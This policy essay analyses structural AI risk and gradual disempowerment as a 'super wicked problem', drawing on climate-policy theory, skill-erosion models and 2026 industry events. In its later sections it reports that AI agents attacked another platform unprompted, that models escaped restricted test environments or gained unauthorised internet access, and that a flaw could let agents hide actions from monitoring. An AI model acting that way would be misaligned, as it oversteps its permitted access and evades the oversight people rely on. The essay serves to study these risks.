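# Structural AI risk as a super wicked problem, and policies designed to be hard to reverse

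## Super wicked problems and structural AI risk

A super wicked problem is a policy problem with four features: time is running out, the people trying to solve it also help to cause it, the necessary central authority is weak or missing, and governments irrationally put off acting. The environmental policy scholars Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld introduced the term in 2007 to describe climate change. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account and proposed addressing such problems by starting with small policies that become harder to reverse, and cover more people, over time.

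Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives and institutions, without any single accident or misuse. The most serious version is a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture. Since 2018 some researchers have argued that AI policy, like climate change, is a super wicked problem. If they are right, the remedy devised for climate change might also apply to AI.

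### From wicked to super wicked

The older term, "wicked problem", comes from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who published their account in 1973. They used "wicked" to mean hard to pin down, not evil. An engineer can usually state what load a bridge must carry and check whether a design will carry it. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties that make social policy different, and three of them convey the idea.

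A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. People who blame poverty on a shortage of jobs will look for different remedies from people who blame bad schools, and no neutral description of poverty exists to settle which group has identified the right problem. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, work ends when time, money or patience runs out, rather than when someone has verified a solution. Finally, every attempt at a solution is a one-shot operation. A government that reforms its pension system changes people's savings and careers, and cannot undo those changes before trying a different reform.

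Levin and colleagues accepted all this but thought that it "arguably" described most policy problems. Health care, tax reform and hunger are all wicked in this sense, so the label does little to help a policymaker identify which ones need unusual treatment. *Position* treats wickedness as a matter of degree, so that researchers ask how wicked a problem is and in what respects. Levin and colleagues instead added four features that they thought distinguished a smaller class of problems.

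Time is running out to address climate change. In most political contests the losing side can try again, as supporters of universal health care in the United States did under Barack Obama, with a different result, after failing in 1993. Advocates of climate policy cannot count on a second chance, because emissions affect the atmosphere whatever compromise a legislature reaches, and at some point the damage becomes too great to stop or reverse. When Levin and colleagues wrote, United Nations negotiators were working towards an agreement that might not take legal force until 2020, after the date by which scientists thought global emissions had to peak.

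The people who cause a super wicked problem also try to solve it. According to the figures in the 2012 paper, American homes produced roughly 17 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles another 20 per cent. A climate campaigner who heats a house and drives to meetings therefore adds to the emissions she campaigns against. Disputes over abortion or a military intervention divide people into opposing camps much more clearly.

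Central authority is weak or absent. Every global problem is harder to solve without a world government, but climate policy also has to work across economic sectors and several levels of government within each country. Carbon markets have therefore developed separately, with one across the European Union and others among groups of American states and Canadian provinces, and there is only some coordination between them.

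Finally, policies discount the future irrationally. Governments announce cuts for a distant year, but as that year approaches the costs seem as large as before, so they delay again. Levin and colleagues compare this to a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway. They call it irrational because almost no country had policies consistent with the scientific evidence, not because governments used the wrong discount rate, the figure by which economists mark down future costs and benefits. They also think this failure results partly from the other features, so it should not count as wholly separate evidence that a problem is super wicked.

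Levin and colleagues call the result of this combination a tragedy, because people recognise that they must act soon to avoid catastrophe, but the immediate burden of acting still overwhelms the political system. Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" describes individuals who ruin a shared resource by each taking too much, whereas Levin and colleagues are concerned with a society that acts against its own later interests. They therefore look for policies that "constrain our future selves".

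They developed the features with climate change in mind and call it the prototypical case, so its good fit does not test the scheme. Any other problem must be shown to have each feature before it is called super wicked.

### Structural risk and the loss of human influence

Discussions of AI risk have long divided harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse is a person using AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video of a politician. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes. They compared AI to the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on the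 First World War. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as their designers intended, and they could contribute to the war without anyone misusing them.

A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same, whereas the risk of misuse or an accident would have fallen substantially if the criminal or the engineer had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe liken structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

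AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI could make it easier to track missiles and submarines, and a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system was used in the fighting. Competitive pressure can also make AI systems less safe. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death could reasonably count as an accident too, since the categories overlap. The structural category is most useful for describing causes that the other two leave out.

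*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a structural risk on the largest scale. It argues that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people explicitly influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and the paper suggests that this implicit influence may matter more. Firms pay people for work and compete to sell them what they want. Workers receive around 60 per cent of American national income, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas need people to hold them, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them.

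AI weakens the need for people wherever it does their work better or more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses ground to one that does not, and a government that relies on human analysts and soldiers fears falling behind its rivals. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. It is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since a firm that held back would mostly just lose business to its competitors.

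A government that relies on taxing its citizens has reason to keep them educated, productive and reasonably willing to pay, and historians have linked that dependence to the growth of political representation. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on the profits of a few AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were idle or discontented. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens for that reason. Oil states still need human police and soldiers, who may refuse an order, but a state with automated security forces would be free of that check too. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the government does.

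Although states, markets and culture can restrain one another, Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in each would reinforce losses in the others, until people could no longer win back what they had given up. A healthy government could respond to an economy that no longer needed workers by taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state came to depend less on them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades, and use the favourable rules they won to grow richer still. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, and they think it could end in human extinction.

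The argument proposes a chain of plausible mechanisms but does not measure them. It assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into others. It also assumes that institutions respond to people largely because they need people, and that laws, habits and moral beliefs could not keep institutions responsive for long on their own. The second assumption is harder to check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this implicit influence is difficult to appreciate because nobody has seen it absent. Rentier states are the nearest comparison, but they provide much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

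### The first attempts to apply the frame to AI

Gruetzemacher (2018) presented *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* as the first paper to treat AI policy this way. He divided the field's problems into three classes. The top class was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a general-purpose system able to improve itself. The second class, below it, covered problems of "narrow" AI, which is built for particular tasks. His examples were mass job automation and the militarisation of AI. He judged the problems in both classes super wicked. The third class held "ancillary" problems such as algorithmic accountability, which he considered wicked but not super wicked.

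The problems are also entangled, in his account. Mass unemployment might bring populists to power, for example, and a populist government might abandon earlier agreements on AI safety. Gruetzemacher thought AGI so bound up with the rest that it might deserve a class of its own, a "super, super wicked problem", though he added that the wording hardly mattered. The core of his case is a table that takes the features one by one:

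| Feature | AGI | Job automation | Militarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most experts expect AGI within 100 years | 47% of US jobs face a high risk of automation over two decades | The US military already uses autonomous drones and spends billions on autonomous weapons |
| No central authority | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI; private groups coordinate poorly | No intergovernmental body deals specifically with mass automation | No dedicated body exists, though UN talks on conventional weapons cover the topic |
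| Causers also seek to solve it | Part of what people spend helps firms to make money from AI | Firms gain by automating, and regulation would hurt a country's own economy | States want to perfect the weapons before they accept limits |
| Irrational discounting | Early systems improve life, so people will not choose delay | Voters and politicians weigh short-term benefits | Governments choose strategic advantage over long-term welfare |

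The first row relies on forecasts and reporting from 2016 and 2017, and is weaker than it looks. Most experts expected AGI within a hundred years, but that does not establish a deadline. The 47 per cent figure, from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, is an estimate of how many jobs were exposed to automation, and it does not show when governments would lose the ability to respond. The row on central authority describes the institutions of 2018. Still, the table sets out what one would have to show to call structural AI risk a super wicked problem, and the entries on incentives have aged better because they do not depend on predicted dates.

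Gruetzemacher also saw a limit to the climate analogy. He wrote that all stakeholders benefit from cooperation on climate change, but not on AI. He gave little support for this, and it seems too optimistic about climate policy, which imposes near-term costs that many people would rather avoid. It may also be too pessimistic about AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural risks are collective risks, so even rivals can gain by managing them together, as they did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. However, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) assumes that unsafe AGI would threaten everyone and still concludes that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because so many laboratories, companies and countries are involved. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change than Gruetzemacher's contrast suggests, because those who adopt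 the technology gain from it while the loss of influence spreads across the population.

Later writers have disagreed about whether even the milder label, "wicked problem", fits. In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) matched AGI to all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties and claimed that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, although Gruetzemacher had done so seven years before. Doker's most convincing example is that the solution depends on how the problem is formulated, since an engineering problem calls for better computation while an ethical one calls for aligning AGI's behaviour with human values. Doker concludes that regulation should remain open-ended and adaptive, which is in tension with making policies hard to reverse.

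Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They expected partial solutions to suitably precise versions of the problems, which include economic disruption and governance. That seems right for a question such as whether a given system performs reliably. Precision helps less with preserving human influence, because people disagree about how much to keep and in which institutions, and choosing a more precise definition would mean taking a side.

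None of these applications is about gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher's column on job automation comes closest, but it covers only the economic part. It is therefore still unclear whether the gradual loss of human influence has the four features that Levin and colleagues found in climate change. Even if it does, their remedy, designed path dependence, might not work here. Policies of this kind survive because the people who benefit from them have the power to defend them, and gradual disempowerment would take that power away.

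## Is time running out, and what sets the deadline?

The deadline in climate policy comes from outside politics, which is why Levin and colleagues call the natural environment "the final arbiter" of whether a policy is adequate. They cite a 2006 estimate that emissions had to peak within roughly ten years. Such an estimate may be wrong, but scientists can improve it, because the warming effect of carbon dioxide does not depend on people's opinions.

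Structural AI risk has no physical deadline like the one that the buildup of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere sets for climate change. No law of nature prevents a firm from rehiring its accountants or a government from going back to human caseworkers. If time is running out, it must be because such reversals become too expensive, or because the people who want them lose the power to bring them about.

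Growing dependence on AI could do both. Going back is harder once an organisation has lost its skilled staff, paid for data centres and rearranged its work around AI. People whose work nobody needs also have less to bargain with. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on automation before they lose all incentive to do so. It too compares such a future with the oil states, but wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A state can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome for AI, in which the economy grows and people stay well off but play a smaller part in economic decisions. People could therefore pass this kind of deadline without any hardship to warn them.

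### Why dependence might be hard to reverse

*AI Debris* (2026) points out that organisations often expect human skills to return once they remove an AI system. They may instead find that they are short of skilled staff, that unwritten knowledge has gone, and that people no longer trust their own judgement. Researchers have reported some evidence of skill loss among experienced endoscopists after routine AI assistance, and have linked habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory.

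*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites those findings and models how the loss could trap a whole population. Each worker in the model either works alone or uses AI. A worker's skill ranges from 0 to 1, rising towards 1 with practice and falling towards 0 with reliance on AI. Unaided work pays according to skill, while AI-assisted work pays a fixed amount, *b*, regardless of skill. Workers occasionally look at what a colleague earns and are more likely to copy someone who earns more.

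A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is greater than 1, the value of expert work. Going back is harder. The first people to give up AI start with almost no skill, earn little, and may return to AI before they have relearned much. Independent work spreads only if each of these "holdouts" converts, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, exceeds *b*. If earnings have only a slight effect on whom people copy, the population returns to independent work when

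*b* < ρ / (1 + ρ),

where ρ compares the speed at which people relearn with the rate at which they change their behaviour. Lambiotte's main example sets ρ at 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.29, or 0.32 when earnings matter more. AI that is worth anywhere between a third of expert work and the whole of it can therefore sustain either a population of experts or a population of dependent users. Which one results depends on history.

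A temporary advantage can lead to lasting dependence on AI. In one set of simulations, where workers also occasionally switched at random, Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while and then restored it, as a period of low prices might do. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every population went back to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17, none did. If workers reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold for lasting dependence is around four months.

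That figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and its workers differ only in skill and behaviour. The trap can also disappear if AI-assisted work loses enough value as more people produce similar output. Users and non-users then coexist.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies a broader ability, that of diagnosing unfamiliar problems and trying out alternatives. Rebuilding it is hardest from a low base, because the mentors and routines that would help have gone too. In the simplest version of the model, capacity *z*, again between 0 and 1, changes at the rate

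*r s z*²(1 − *z*) − *d*(1 − *s*)*z*,

where *s* is the amount of exploratory work people do, *r* is how fast such work builds capacity, and *d* is how fast capacity decays without it. AI that supplies ready answers lowers *s*. If *z* falls far enough in the meantime, it goes on falling even after people stop using AI.

With the values Battu uses as an illustration (*r* = 4, *d* = 1, and *s* = 0.85 without AI), growth and decay balance at about 0.05 and 0.95. Giving up AI would therefore fail to restore capacity only if capacity had already fallen below about 5 per cent of its maximum, although other values would put this threshold higher. The result also depends on the assumption about low bases, without which recovery is smooth, and it reverses if AI prompts people to explore more. Battu's more worrying point is that performance on familiar tasks can stay high while capacity falls, so nobody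 notices the loss until circumstances change.

Progress in AI affects the deadline because it changes how much people delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find that if people hand over more work whenever AI appears to outperform them, a more capable system can widen the range of starting points from which they end up with low skill. A more capable system also makes delegation look beneficial for longer. Dependence can begin before a capable system exists. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make redundant. For example, a student might abandon a translation degree.

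Firms may also stay with AI simply because it remains cheaper. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), once AI becomes the cheaper option after allowing for risk, a firm's best choice does not revert to human work. This holds only if human labour costs and the constraints on the firm stay fixed, and it assumes that switching costs are negligible. The firm could therefore return to human work if a tax or price rise made AI the more expensive option. Substantial switching costs would slow the move to AI and then obstruct the move back.

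Those costs could be severe for governments. A tax office that had automated its assessments and dismissed its assessors would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would interrupt the state's revenue. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of influence, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

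### The comparison with fossil fuels

Fossil fuels are the best-known example of a technology that a society came to depend on and later wanted to leave. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) describes how fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them developed together until they kept alternatives out. Once a country has built power stations and motorways, it also has engineers trained to run them, agencies set up to regulate them and voters who have bought houses a long drive from work. Levin and colleagues cite Unruh's work to argue that path dependence, in which earlier choices change how difficult or likely later ones are, helped cause climate change.

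AI is attracting investment on a comparable scale. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) quotes a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. The two forms of dependence are also physically connected. Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite its purchases of renewable energy.

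The analogy with coal power has limits. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas a coal-fired power station can run for forty, so the owners of AI equipment will have less old capital to protect at any given time. But AI systems may be harder to replace. A wind farm can take over from a coal plant without customers noticing, while replacing an AI system may require people who need years of training.

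A more important difference is that dependence on AI might leave people without the power to demand a change of policy. Drivers who depend on petrol keep that power because they still vote, pay taxes and do work that others need. In structural AI risk, dependence also both slows the response and creates the deadline, whereas in climate change, reliance on fossil fuels slows the response but the deadline comes from the atmosphere.

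### What the figures on pace measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend has become harder to check.

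Anthropic also reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. The company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace, which suggests that research has not yet sped up as much as Claude's share of the work has grown.

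Adoption elsewhere has been much slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to July. At that rate the share would take more than two years to double. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary widely. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition of AGI explains some of the gap.

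Legislation is slow compared with the faster of these trends. The European Union has postponed some of its requirements for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If task length doubles every four months, it would increase sixteenfold during that delay, so a model that could manage one-hour tasks at the start would have successors that could manage tasks of two working days by the end. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same period, task length would increase about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and more than fortyfold if it doubled every 89 days.

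None of these calculations measures lost influence. A law firm could use a model capable of two-day tasks to prepare drafts and leave every decision to its partners, while a welfare agency could let a crude scoring program decide who receives benefits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that they often regain it once someone fixes the underlying failure. The adoption figure is not a direct measure either, since it counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that lets AI approve its loans. Better evidence would include how long an organisation could operate without its AI systems, how many people it still trains to do the work, and how much of a government's revenue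 comes from taxes on wages.

### Whether people would interrupt the process

Even if a trend towards dependence has been measured, it may not continue. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would resist it. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them, and so portray a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

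Jedlička thinks expectations about advanced AI can change events before the technology does. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. A prediction of disempowerment might have the opposite effect and provoke the action that prevents it. Jedlička calls a sufficiently powerful reaction to such expectations a "social singularity", an upheaval caused by the anticipation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

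He uses past examples to suggest how resistance might begin. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI during their 2023 strike. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Differences between countries could also interrupt the process. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so he thinks a uniform worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

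This is a fair criticism of any account that treats disempowerment as the natural result of better technology. But some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes would speed up disempowerment. He expects people to become attached to AI companions, and he expects employees of AI companies and their suppliers to become a political bloc that defends further dependence on AI. He also concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order for decades. Events could follow the gradual scenario "for an extended period", he acknowledges, before unrest interrupted them.

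The best reply is that resistance depends on leverage that AI would weaken. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. A strike would do little harm to employers who no longer needed their workers. Kulveit and colleagues give a similar answer when they ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They expect unions to lose bargaining power as AI alternatives appear, while AI companies have more to spend on lobbying. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that delegation erodes the expertise people need to contest a decision, but it does not test this claim.

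The reply is persuasive about a late stage of the process but much less so about the present, when employers and governments still need people. Pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies long after they stop working, which seems to contradict the idea that influence depends on being needed. However, those states still rely on other people's work and taxes, so the example does not show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

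### A deadline that people can move

Time is running out to address structural AI risk, but in a weaker sense than for climate change. The models show how dependence could become hard to reverse, and there is evidence that people lose skills when they rely on machines. But nobody has shown that a whole economy is close to a point of no return, and the doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete can't be used to predict when one would reach it. It is more reasonable to expect that changing course will become harder, and that people will have less power to demand it, at different times in different institutions.

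People also have more control over this deadline than over the one in climate policy. They can postpone dangerous warming by cutting emissions, but they cannot change how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. With AI, they can change how people's skills respond to its use. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold for returning to independent work rose from 0.32 to 0.49, so a population could give up AI even when it was worth nearly half as much as expert work. Battu suggests apprenticeships, protected time for practice, and asking people for their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. A hospital postpones the deadline when it has its doctors read some scans unaided, but brings it closer if it closes a training programme because it expects AI to do the work.

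The losing side can still try again on AI, as it can on health care. Nearly four in five American firms do not report using AI, and most of the people who know how to do the work without it are still there. Precautions such as training and fallback systems are therefore much cheaper now than they would be after a generation had stopped learning those skills.

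## AI developers as both cause and remedy, and the lack of a central authority

The second feature Levin and colleagues found in climate change is that the people trying to solve it also help cause it. Two groups might play a similar part in structural AI risk. A few AI developers warn about the technology while building it. A much larger number of firms, public agencies and individuals hand work and decisions over to AI, and the effects of their separate choices accumulate.

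### Two kinds of causer

AI developers fit Levin and colleagues' second feature as worded, since they help cause the problem and also say they want to solve it. But this feature makes climate change difficult because almost everyone contributes to it, whereas very few people build advanced AI. The developers are more like an oil company that asks for limits on drilling than a commuter who worries about the climate. There are few enough leading developers that a legislature could name each one.

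Delegation to AI is much closer to the climate case. A trade union might campaign against automation while using AI to translate its leaflets, and an official drafting rules on AI might ask a chatbot to summarise consultation responses. Both uses save time and do no noticeable harm. If the union or the official stopped, people in general would still lose influence at about the same rate, so even someone who cares about the problem has little reason to give up the convenience unless others do too.

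However, delegating some tasks to AI matters much more than delegating others, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. Letting AI decide who receives welfare benefits takes far more influence away from people than letting it translate leaflets. A government could leave most everyday uses alone and concentrate on decisions like those about benefits, although it would still have to deal with thousands of employers and agencies.

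Slowing AI developers down or making their products safer might not be enough, because developers are not the only cause of the risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, a developer might sell a perfectly obedient model to a government that used it to replace officials who could have refused an order. Preventing that would require the government to behave differently, whatever the developer did. Developers still affect the timing, because their progress determines how soon AI can replace people. A slowdown would give everyone else more time to choose which decisions to keep in human hands.

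### The developers' calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company employees, and he used the same phrase for his own plan.

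The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, but the other two need cooperation.

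Amodei defends building a technology that he considers dangerous by arguing that if careful companies abstained, the world would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology first. He also thinks that a successful and careful company can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. On this account, developers are both cause and remedy, but the account is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

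Other developers offered qualified support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary on the replies. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

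Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A Just Security essay on AI governance, published before the European Union adopted its AI Act, suggested that one reason large companies ask for regulation is that friendly rules could strengthen their position and raise competitors' costs. These incentives are a good reason not to let a company decide for itself how much caution is enough, though they don't show that Amodei is insincere or wrong about the danger. Amodei accepts that self-regulation cannot be the whole solution.

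### Why a firm might want a slowdown and still not slow alone

A simple game shows how a firm could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race. Suppose two firms each choose whether to slow down or race, and each ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is Firm A's ranking and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
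| Firm A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A does better by racing, because it ranks taking the lead (4) above slowing together (3). If B races, A still does better by racing, because falling behind is its worst outcome. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get their second-worst outcome, although both would prefer to slow together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

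Anthropic has acted much like a firm with the preferences in the table, which would accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. For now, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. In February 2026 it had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

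According to the table, no firm will slow down alone, but two did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

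Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay did not follow an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the start moved from November to January, and that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

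The table misleads partly because it assumes racing is always better for the firm. A developer whose agents break into other organisations' computers may face lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company in that position might prefer to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

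It also offers only two choices, but a firm can slow down a little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long could erase much of Anthropic's lead, but the company could probably still compete. Firms also respond to one another over time, as OpenAI did when it matched the promise on evaluators.

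A more realistic version of the game would explain why firms pause on their own, but not for long enough. Imagine that each week of delay costs a firm 5 units in lost business, and that the first five weeks prevent harm worth 14, 11, 8, 6 and 4 units respectively. If half of that harm would fall on the firm itself, it waits two weeks, because the third week would save it only 4 units. Someone who counted all the harm would want the firm to wait four weeks. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on the firm, it would not wait at all.

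These numbers are invented, but the last case matters most for gradual disempowerment. A developer suffers directly if its agents attack another company, but very little if its customers replace their staff with a reliable model, and it earns money from those customers. All the pauses of 2026 were about security or alignment, where one would expect self-interest to make a firm cautious, so they are weak evidence that developers would slow down to protect human influence.

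Even firms that wanted to slow down together would have trouble arranging it, because each would need to know that the other had kept its promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators who might check have not yet had the access they were promised. He thinks the companies are doing useful things but also want to protect their intellectual property. The Straits Times reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

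Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat this as a practical problem for companies that want to cooperate on safety. Amodei also says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

### Who has authority over AI?

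A government could solve the developers' dilemma by punishing any firm that raced ahead. Levin and colleagues' third feature concerns whether a suitable authority exists. An authority over structural AI risk would need the power to give orders and some control over the decisions that cause the loss of influence.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, uses its AI Office as an example of centralised authority, because the AI Act applies the same mandatory rules in every member state. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine the developer, and restrict or end the model's availability on the European market. This authority depends largely on developers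 wanting to sell in Europe. It also applies only to the models themselves, so a bank could still replace its loan officers with a model that met every requirement. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses come closer to addressing the problem of delegation, but the Union has postponed some of them.

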